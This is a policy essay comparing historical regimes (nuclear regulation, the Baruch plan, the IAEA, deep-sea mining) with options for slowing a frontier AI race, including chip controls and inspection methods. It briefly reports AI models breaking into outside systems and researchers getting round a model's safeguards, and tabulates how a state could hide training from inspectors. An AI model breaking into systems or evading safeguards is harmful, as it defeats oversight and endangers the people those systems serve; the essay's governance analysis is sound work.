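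The scientists also decided which dangers to discuss, concentrating on laboratory accidents and largely setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Because the feared accidents never happened, the episode provides little evidence about whether self-government would have worked if the danger had proved real.

### AI companies as their own regulators

In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known promise of self-restraint in AI when it promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It withdrew the promise less than three years later, in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

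In Gan's model, restraint by one of three laboratories reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. This gives the argument some support, but the reduction is still substantial, so the model does not show that pausing alone would be pointless. A company's unilateral promise also gives others little protection, because the company can cancel it just when keeping it becomes expensive.

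A joint promise might last longer, but American competition law treats an agreement among rivals to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices, and good intentions do little to excuse it. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the argument. Laboratories that agreed to slow down for safety would risk the same ruling.

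Competition law has a good purpose here, because a joint slowdown could also save the laboratories money and protect the leaders from challengers. If the government still wants a slowdown, it can order one, or Congress can exempt a particular agreement. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives those companies a legal defence against competition lawsuits.

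The White House chose a looser kind of agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic and Musk for xAI, along with Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang. The signatories agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

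1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

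The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, and the text that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length sets no limit on speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

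The third layer is the most useful, because an outside auditor may notice what employees have learned to overlook. But each company would choose its own auditor, who would report to the company's board. Gujarat's factories also chose their own auditors before the experiment that made those auditors more honest. The second layer depends on managers who listen. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

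Seven AI companies, and then eight more, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The new accord sets out more specific internal arrangements, but a company that breaks its commitments still loses only some of its reputation.

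Laboratories mostly lack the conditions that helped the gold miners. A miner could see whether his neighbour was working, but a laboratory can hide a training run from its rivals. A leading laboratory also has little reason to write rules as if it might soon be the newcomer. Above all, much of the possible harm would fall on people who have no vote at the companies' meetings.

### The record of one national regulator

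A national regulator can bind every company in the country, including those that would never join a club. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed nuclear power plants for about 50 years, so its record helps show what such an agency can know and how it can go wrong.

The NRC has nearly 3,000 staff and keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can walk in without warning, look at equipment and read maintenance records. CAISI had about 30 staff in 2026 and depended on AI companies to give it access. An AI regulator might therefore have to grow much larger before it could check laboratories' claims for itself.

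Most of the NRC's budget of nearly $1 billion a year comes from fees charged to the companies it licenses. The fees spare taxpayers that cost, but politicians still have power over the agency because Congress decides how much it may spend. Pete Domenici, who oversaw the agency's budget in the Senate, later wrote that in 1998 he had threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency changed its approach to regulation. Because applicants pay for each hour of review, they also have a reason to complain about thorough reviews, and the charges are hardest on small companies.

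The clearest evidence of capture comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that parts on top of the reactor were cracked, and they drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection. The owner wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. As a compromise, the agency let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

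The agency's inspector general concluded that it had waited largely to limit the owner's financial losses. Managers disputed this. He also found that they seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, although the law let them act once they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. This could happen without bribery because the cost of a shutdown was certain and immediate, while the danger was only suspected.

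Other critics say the NRC is too cautious. It approved no new reactor projects between 1978 and 2012, though high construction costs, weak demand for electricity and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged companies from applying. An agency can be too lenient with existing licence holders and too strict with newcomers at the same time, and both mistakes protect established companies.

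Politicians can capture an agency too. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a sweeping revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules and an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. In June he dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The statute allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Hanson said Trump had given no cause.

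Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency because critics believed it put promotion ahead of safety. The three AI bills before Congress would all put their new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Creating a separate agency would be an easy way to reduce this conflict of interest. The agency could also collect a fixed levy from large laboratories instead of hourly fees, and make senior staff wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated.

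Even with these weaknesses, a national regulator is the most practical choice for AI at present. It can compel disclosure, punish companies that refuse, and require laboratories to slow down together, which competition law makes it risky for them to arrange themselves. It has much less authority over foreign laboratories, because it can refuse them access to the home market but cannot inspect or stop their work in another country.

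### A plan to put the atom under one owner

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its scientists expected others to build them within a few years. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, headed a committee that asked consultants for a plan to control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, led the consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

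The consultants rejected a simple ban backed by inspectors. Factories that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of every country that ran one. Talented scientists would also not want to spend long policing a technology that other people were developing.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan instead gave the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium mines and run all the plants that could make bomb material. It would also do its own research, so that its staff would know as much as anyone who might try to deceive them. Countries could get licences for safer activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine.

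This made violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority was allowed to enrich uranium, a secret national enrichment plant would prove a violation, whatever its owner said about its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would not gain a decisive lead, and other countries would have time to respond.

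President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its ownership of the mines. His most important addition was swift and certain punishment for violators, who would not be able to protect themselves with a veto in the UN Security Council.

The Soviet Union would not give up the veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where the United States had far more allies. It also objected to the order of events, because the United States would keep its bombs until the authority was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspection and stop its own programme. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic bombs and settle the controls later,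 which would have shifted the greater initial risk to the United States.

At the end of December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Baruch's terms gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but the original plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his government was unlikely to let foreigners own mines and factories on Soviet territory. Many members of Congress would also have resisted handing American plants to an international authority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

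### What the atomic inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own the dangerous plants. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, most countries promised to accept these checks and not to build nuclear weapons, but the five countries that the treaty recognised as nuclear powers did not have to do either.

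Inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They usually aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for one bomb, and to detect it within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. Setting this time limit gives other governments time to act.

The IAEA has found serious violations. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. But the agency can only report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

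Inspectors can also miss what a government does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

An AI authority could count large data centres and advanced chips, much as the IAEA counts nuclear material. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. A model's parameters are also far easier to copy and hide than plutonium. The authority would therefore need access to computer logs and staff as well as buildings.

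It would also need the two leading countries to join. The seabed authority and the proposed AI treaties share this problem. In the autumn of 2026 there was little sign that the two countries would join. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, although a summit with its president, Xi Jinping, had made some progress.

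### Merging the racers

A more drastic remedy is to replace competing laboratories with one joint project. The project would bear all the danger it created and have no rivals, so it could slow down without losing the prize. It could adopt something like the common rule in Gan's model without negotiating it among competitors.

This argument works only if the project includes the racers who matter. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal hosted by the University of Oxford, would leave out the two most important, the United States and China. It calls on "bridge powers", meaning other countries with substantial AI resources, to build frontier models together so that they don't depend on American or Chinese systems. The American and Chinese governments could use those systems to collect data, or could cut off access to them.

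Pooling makes economic sense. Running a model costs more as the number of users grows, but training it costs the same whether ten million or a hundred million people will use it, so countries that share the training cost can afford a much larger model than any one of them could alone. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though attracting them would take high salaries and an impressive project.

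Hardware is the main weakness. By the proposal's figures, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a leading type of AI chip. China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. Europe planned five large centres by 2027 with at least 100,000 chips each, or about 500,000 in total. That would be less than half the American total two years earlier, although newer chips would be more powerful. The proposal also projects that a single leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, roughly what the European Union had committed to all its centres.

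Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership need not match American spending if it chooses its research well. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also expect customers to pay for reliable models from countries with strong data protection. These are good reasons to think the partnership could produce useful AI, but weaker reasons to think it could catch up with laboratories that now use their own models to speed up research.

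The partnership hopes to "track or even surpass the AI frontier". If it caught up, it would add another competitor to the race, and in Gan's model a fourth racing laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. A public project could behave better than the laboratories in the model, for example by publishing its safety research and refusing to hurry. But its member governments would be paying for it because they feared falling behind, so the project would find it hard not to hurry.

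The precedents the proposal mentions show the difference. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, member countries share machines and publish their results, so being first brings credit but little economic or military power. Airbus, which European countries created to build airliners, probably brought airlines better and cheaper aircraft, but it intensified competition by giving the American manufacturer Boeing a strong rival.

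A single American project would merge more of the leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

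The safeguards she proposes include a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block the training of each new model. Either leaders or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue, and employees could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people responsible for reducing that risk would not be assessing their own work.

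These safeguards would help with honest mistakes, but they are weaker against a president who wants to use the project for personal or party advantage, because a president who can dismiss a nuclear commissioner might also dismiss a board member. Competing laboratories at least limit what any one of them can do and check each other's claims, as Amazon's researchers did when they found a way round Fable's safeguards. A merged project would lose that check, and one wrong belief about safety could affect all its models at once.

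The project might also keep racing. An all-American merger would still compete with China, and creating a huge secret programme could convince Chinese leaders that they needed one too. The Manhattan Project had no domestic rivals, yet it continued after the German danger had gone because its leaders by then had other reasons to finish. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to plan from the start for the possibility of abandoning rapid development.

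Sharing control among several countries would make it harder for one leader to misuse the project, but the project would also be slower to act in an emergency. The United States and China would both have to join to end the main race, and each would have to trust the other with its best methods and people. A smaller merger might be easier. As in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, governments could give only the most dangerous work to a joint body and leave ordinary products to separate companies. They would first have to agree on a list of AI research that is too dangerous for a company to do alone, and then keep revising it as the technology changed.

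## Keeping outsiders and defectors from restarting the race

An ordering body with sensible rules and honest staff can still lose control of a race if a member cheats in secret, a member leaves once the prize is close, or a country that never joined goes ahead under its own rules. If everyone faces a trust dilemma, reliable inspection may be enough to keep them cooperating. Otherwise the body also needs a penalty or benefit large enough to change what they choose.

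| Who restarts the race | What others can see | How soon | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member that cheats | What inspectors, records and informers reveal | Weeks to years | A good chance of being caught and losing the benefits of membership |
| An outsider | Often a public permit, a ship or a large building | Often at once | Benefits that only members get, or pressure on the outsider's suppliers and customers |
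| A member that leaves | Usually a formal notice, which must come three months ahead under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Before it leaves, if it obeys the treaty | Losing equipment, trade or protection that it has come to depend on |

Deep-sea mining shows how hard it is to deal with an outsider. One company still holds contracts with the international authority but has asked the United States, which never joined, for permission to mine many of the same areas.

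### Who may mine the deep seabed

Polymetallic nodules are lumps of rock, often about the size of a potato, that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Huge numbers lie several kilometres down in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that belongs to no country.

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made these minerals the common heritage of humankind. No country may claim them, and the financial benefits of mining must be shared fairly among all countries. The convention put the International Seabed Authority (ISA) in charge of organising and controlling this mining. The ISA now has more than 170 members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). A council of 36 member countries approves contracts and drafts the rules, with advice from a commission of 41 experts.

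A company needs a member country to sponsor it. An exploration contract gives the company the sole right to survey an area for 15 years, and the council can extend it by five years at a time. Commercial mining requires a separate contract.

The ISA also reserves areas so that companies from rich countries don't take all the best ground. An applicant from an industrial country normally has to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA keeps one part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining organisation that it would run itself. The applicant doesn't know which part it will get, so it has reason to divide the area fairly. Companies from rich countries can still reach reserved areas if a developing country sponsors them. The Canadian firm The Metals Company, for example, explores through one subsidiary sponsored by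 Nauru and another by Tonga.

Nobody has mined the area commercially, so there is no revenue to share yet. Members have not agreed how to divide any future revenue, or how to compensate countries whose mines on land would lose business. In July 2026 some delegates doubted that mining would earn the ISA enough to make sharing worthwhile.

### Nauru and the two-year deadline

The ISA has been working on its mining code, the rules for commercial mining, since 2014, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Under a 1994 agreement, if a company sponsored by a member intends to apply for a mining contract, that member can ask the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, the application can receive provisional approval without them, according to UiT's *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals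 Exploitation*.

Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, was the first to use this clause. In a letter to the council's president, Nauru (2021) asked for the rules within two years of 30 June 2021.

The council missed the deadline, and members disagreed about what it then had to do. Nauru (2023) argued that the council could not postpone a decision on a pending application and had to approve it provisionally if it met the criteria. Others thought the council could still refuse. The Metals Company never tested the question, because it turned to the United States before applying to the ISA for a mining contract.

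### Permits from Washington

On 27 March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for mining permits under US law. The next day the ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, told the council of her "deep concern" and warned that any mining outside the ISA would violate international law (Carvalho 2025, *Announcement by The Metals Company*).

Four weeks later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) directed the Commerce Department to speed up exploration licences and mining permits for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The department's ocean agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues these licences and permits under a 1980 law. Congress passed that law to serve only until an international system existed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deep-sea miner TMC seeks U.S. exploration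 & exploitation licenses* (2025).

The company soon applied to mine 25,160 square kilometres and explore another 199,895. According to DLA Piper's *Deep sea mining uncovered part three* (2025), these areas might overlap with those the company's Nauru-sponsored subsidiary was exploring under an ISA contract. Applications outside the ISA also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the ISA had reserved for the Enterprise.

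In models of shared hazard, a long detection lag can keep a race going. Here the company had announced its plans, so there was no lag, but the response was slow. The ISA opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company's subsidiaries were keeping to their contracts. In January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors to report any possible breach, and none did. The two subsidiaries then complained to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that the inquiry was unfair. On 18 July the tribunal allowed the inquiry to continue but ordered the ISA to explain to the subsidiaries how it had come about. The council gave its experts until the summer of 2027 to do so.

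That same month, the council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's exploration contract by five years. The experts had found that it met the criteria for renewal, and many members wanted to keep that decision separate from the inquiry. This was fair to a contractor that nobody had found in breach. But it meant that the company had lost none of its rights at the ISA 16 months after announcing its plans.

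NOAA later certified the company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. On 30 September two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December, as reported in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The ISA's council will not resume talks on the mining code until March 2027.

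### How one outsider weakens a common rule

Suppose a mine would be worth 100 to a company on the day it opened, and the ISA would take 10 of that. If the ISA's rules are five years away and the company discounts future income by 10 percent a year, waiting for them is worth 90/1.1⁵ today, or about 56.

With an outside permit, the company could start now and keep the full 100, but there is a chance *p* that lawsuits, boycotts or a new government would make the mine worthless. The outside permit is therefore worth 100(1 − *p*), and the company would wait for the ISA only if *p* were above 44 percent. If the rules were one year away, waiting would be worth about 82, and the company would wait if *p* were above about 18 percent.

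Each year that the ISA's rules are delayed therefore means its members would have to make the outside permit riskier to keep the company from leaving. The outside permit also limits what the ISA can charge. Even if the rules were ready today, a company that saw only a 5 percent risk in going outside would not pay the ISA more than 5.

ISA members have some ways to make mining under an American permit riskier. The permit is exclusive only against Americans and citizens of countries that agree to recognise it, so another country could license a different company to mine the same ground. The Metals Company relies on a Swiss-based contractor for its mining ship and has planned to process nodules in Japan. Both countries belong to the ISA and could forbid their companies to help. Members could also ban imports of the metal. In July the ISA's assembly discussed asking the tribunal whether members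 have a duty not to recognise rights to such minerals, but could not agree on the request.

What happens to The Metals Company will affect other companies. Several more applications are pending under the American law. If The Metals Company gets a permit and keeps its ISA contracts, companies that held back for the ISA will have gained nothing from years of waiting.

### The case for not waiting

The company's complaint about delay is well founded. It said it had spent more than $500 million on technology and environmental research while the rules remained unfinished, according to SeafoodSource's *NGOs, International Seabed Authority condemn plan to begin undersea mining*. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, wanted a regulator willing to give its application "a fair hearing". In his testimony to Congress, *An American Standard for Deep Seabed Nodule Industry*, Barron (2026) said he could hardly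 think of another resource industry that had begun only after decades of environmental research and rule-making. The ISA's own experts found that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned, and that the contractors blamed the missing rules.

The American government can add that it never accepted the ISA's authority. In the executive order, it presented seabed minerals as a way to reduce dependence on foreign adversaries and counter China's influence. It also asked for a study of whether sharing the benefits internationally was feasible, but did not promise other countries a share.

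The strongest argument for delay is that the deep sea is poorly understood and damage to it may be permanent. For that reason, 46 countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Their case is reasonable, but the International Seabed Authority never decided to pause. It repeatedly set deadlines for the rules and missed them, which let members who opposed mining get what they wanted by leaving the rules unfinished. A pause of stated length, with a list of the research to complete, would have been easier to defend.

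The delay does not fully excuse the company either. The company could have applied to the ISA and tested Nauru's argument about provisional approval. It had also benefited from the ISA's protection, because only its subsidiaries had the right to explore their contract areas. Greenpeace objected that the American application used data the subsidiaries had collected there.

### Making chips the reward for joining

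The ISA had little to offer a company that could get a permit elsewhere. An AI authority might have more to offer if its members controlled something every frontier laboratory needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using advanced AI chips this way.

Each country would regulate its own laboratories, requiring a risk assessment before a large training run and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that countries followed them, and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could regain access by correcting its rules.

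The supply of advanced AI chips is unusually easy to control. Many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies, nearly all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The rule would leave most of the electronics trade alone, because only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, since its laboratories would need newer chips to stay competitive.

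But the penalty would take effect slowly. A country that broke the rules would keep the chips it already had, and if it expected a decisive lead within a year, losing access to new chips might not deter it. One way to act faster is to build chips that need regular coded permission to keep working. If a country cheated or left, it would stop receiving permission and its chips would stop working.

Few governments would want to depend on chips that a foreign power could switch off, especially after the United States cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's Fable in June. Belfield mentions chips that several parties control jointly. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder, but the accused country's allies could block a justified shutdown.

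The plan is weakest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so other members would find it hard to cut the United States off. Belfield expected the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, existing export controls and fears of spying. China would then have much the same reason to refuse inspection as the Soviet Union had under the Baruch Plan, and an even stronger reason to make its own chips. In 2024 Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from doing without foreign suppliers, and that smuggling was limited. Other countries might also resent a system in which a few suppliers decided who could develop advanced AI.

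### What inspectors could check

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI. Inspectors would need several methods, because each is easy to evade on its own.

| What they check | What it could reveal | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, through a register and random counts | Chips missing from their registered owner | Use chips that never entered the register |
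| Data centres, through satellite images and visits | Large undeclared sites | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Power, through grid records and heat | More use than the declared work needs | Generate power privately or build smaller |
| Training records, through logs and saved copies of the model | A longer or larger run than the developer declared | Present training as service to customers |

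Belfield suggests that a register could start with reports from just six companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If a tenth of a site's registered chips were missing, a random check of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one missing. If only one in a hundred were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

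An inspector's computer could also help to prove a chip's location by sending a coded question that only that chip could answer and timing the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

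Training records are harder to check because the same chips also serve customers. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save evidence of the model they are working on. Inspectors could ask the developer for records that explain the evidence, then repeat a short part of the training to see whether it gives the same result. A training run usually takes months, so monthly checks could catch a prohibited one before it finished.

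All of this except satellite images and some heat measurements needs the host country's consent. Governments reached the first arms-control agreements in the early 1970s with fewer means of verification, because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. Those agreements relied on satellites, seismographs and spies. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing.

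### What they would miss as training gets cheaper

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train, and each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. The last column shows how long a secret site with 5,000 chips would take to train such a model.

| Years from now | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power | Time needed with 5,000 chips |
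|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 2,000 days |
| 1 | 33,000 | 50 megawatts | 667 days |
| 2 | 11,000 | 17 megawatts | 222 days |
| 3 | 3,700 | 6 megawatts | 74 days |
| 4 | 1,200 | 2 megawatts | 25 days |

The secret site is almost useless at first, since it would need five and a half years to finish the project. But if its owner waited three years for better methods, the site could then finish in less than three months. A two-megawatt site would also be very hard to identify, because many ordinary factories use as much power. If the computing needed fell to a sixth each year, a project would shrink to two megawatts in about two and a half years instead of four.

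Inspectors could lower the limit on unregistered chips as methods improved, but they would have to watch more and more ordinary businesses. Restricting research on better methods would let the limit fall more slowly, but it would be much harder to enforce because a useful idea can fit in a short message. Belfield accepts that his plan loses much of its appeal if progress comes to depend less on huge amounts of computing power, or if developers can spread training over distant sites.

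This is a serious problem for a long halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends building the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then using them. It warns that learning to resume safely might take decades of research. Monitoring large data centres might work for a few years, but in the example above it would fail long before decades had passed. The agenda includes the need for methods that don't depend on compute in its list of about 400 open research questions.

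### How far the others trail

An agreement among the leading laboratories can last only a limited time if others are close behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project's summer estimate was four to eight months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the best open-weight models trail by a similar amount.

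These averages hide large differences between tasks. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the exploit demonstration that led to Fable's shutdown. The gap may also be wider than public tests suggest, because those tests cannot include models that American laboratories keep for their own use.

If open-weight models trail closed models by six months, defenders have about six months after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before anyone with enough hardware can use it without supervision. An agreement therefore has to restrict an open-weight model before it is published. If the developer is in a country that has not joined the agreement, members can only use the remaining time to prepare.

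### Does restraint hand the lead to someone else?

A common objection to slowing down is that a less careful country will take the lead. Whether it does depends on how large the lead is, how much the leader slows down, and how fast the follower can advance on its own.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. Let *s* be its new speed as a fraction of today's, and *f* the follower's speed on the same scale. The follower catches up after 6/(*f* − *s*) months if it is faster; otherwise it never catches up.

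| | The follower keeps today's speed | The follower slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stops | 6 months | 12 months |
| The leader goes at half speed | 12 months | Never |
| The leader goes at three-quarters speed | 24 months | Never |

If the leader stopped, the follower might slow down because it would have fewer new methods and model outputs to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months if American laboratories stopped, which implies that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of today's speed.

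If that estimate is right, the objection holds for a complete stop of more than a year but is much weaker against a moderate slowdown. If the United States slowed to half speed, it would keep its lead or lose it very slowly. For example, if the follower moved at two-thirds speed, a six-month lead would last three years.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A follower that used its own models to speed up research might need the leader less, and one that stole the leader's latest model would close the gap at once. If the leader kept new models private for longer, followers would have less to copy, but the public would also have to wait for them. The leader therefore has to decide in advance how small the gap may become before the slowdown ends.

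### Britain's reason for not acting alone

Britain worries more about losing access to other countries' models than about losing a lead. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to regulate or slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that such a law might cut the country off from the most advanced models, and that no country could pass one alone (Constantin 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials feared that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, could lose its early access to American ones if a new regulator were created.

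That early access is valuable. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a government that learns this before a release has time to warn hospitals and power companies. But the institute depends on the laboratories' goodwill for this access and could easily lose it.

Ordinary sales are probably safer. A company would leave the British market only if obeying the law cost more than its British business was worth, and a safety test is usually cheap compared with sales in a country of nearly 70 million people. American laboratories still sell in the European Union, which has its own AI law, although some companies have delayed releases there and blamed EU rules. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that called for stronger British powers, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

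Reynolds argued that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies but no rules. But Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London, and every laboratory that sells in Britain has customers there that it would want to keep.

Going without a law of this kind does not guarantee Britain's access, because the greater risk may come from the US government. Its June order against Fable cut off British users although Britain had no such law. The secret American review framework may also limit what companies can share with foreign governments.

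Parliament could reduce the risk by passing a law whose testing duty took effect only when the United States adopted a similar one. It could also accept American test results where they covered the same dangers, so companies would not have to repeat the work. Britain would then have its regulator and legal powers ready without being the first to impose the duty. But Congress would effectively decide when the British public got that protection.
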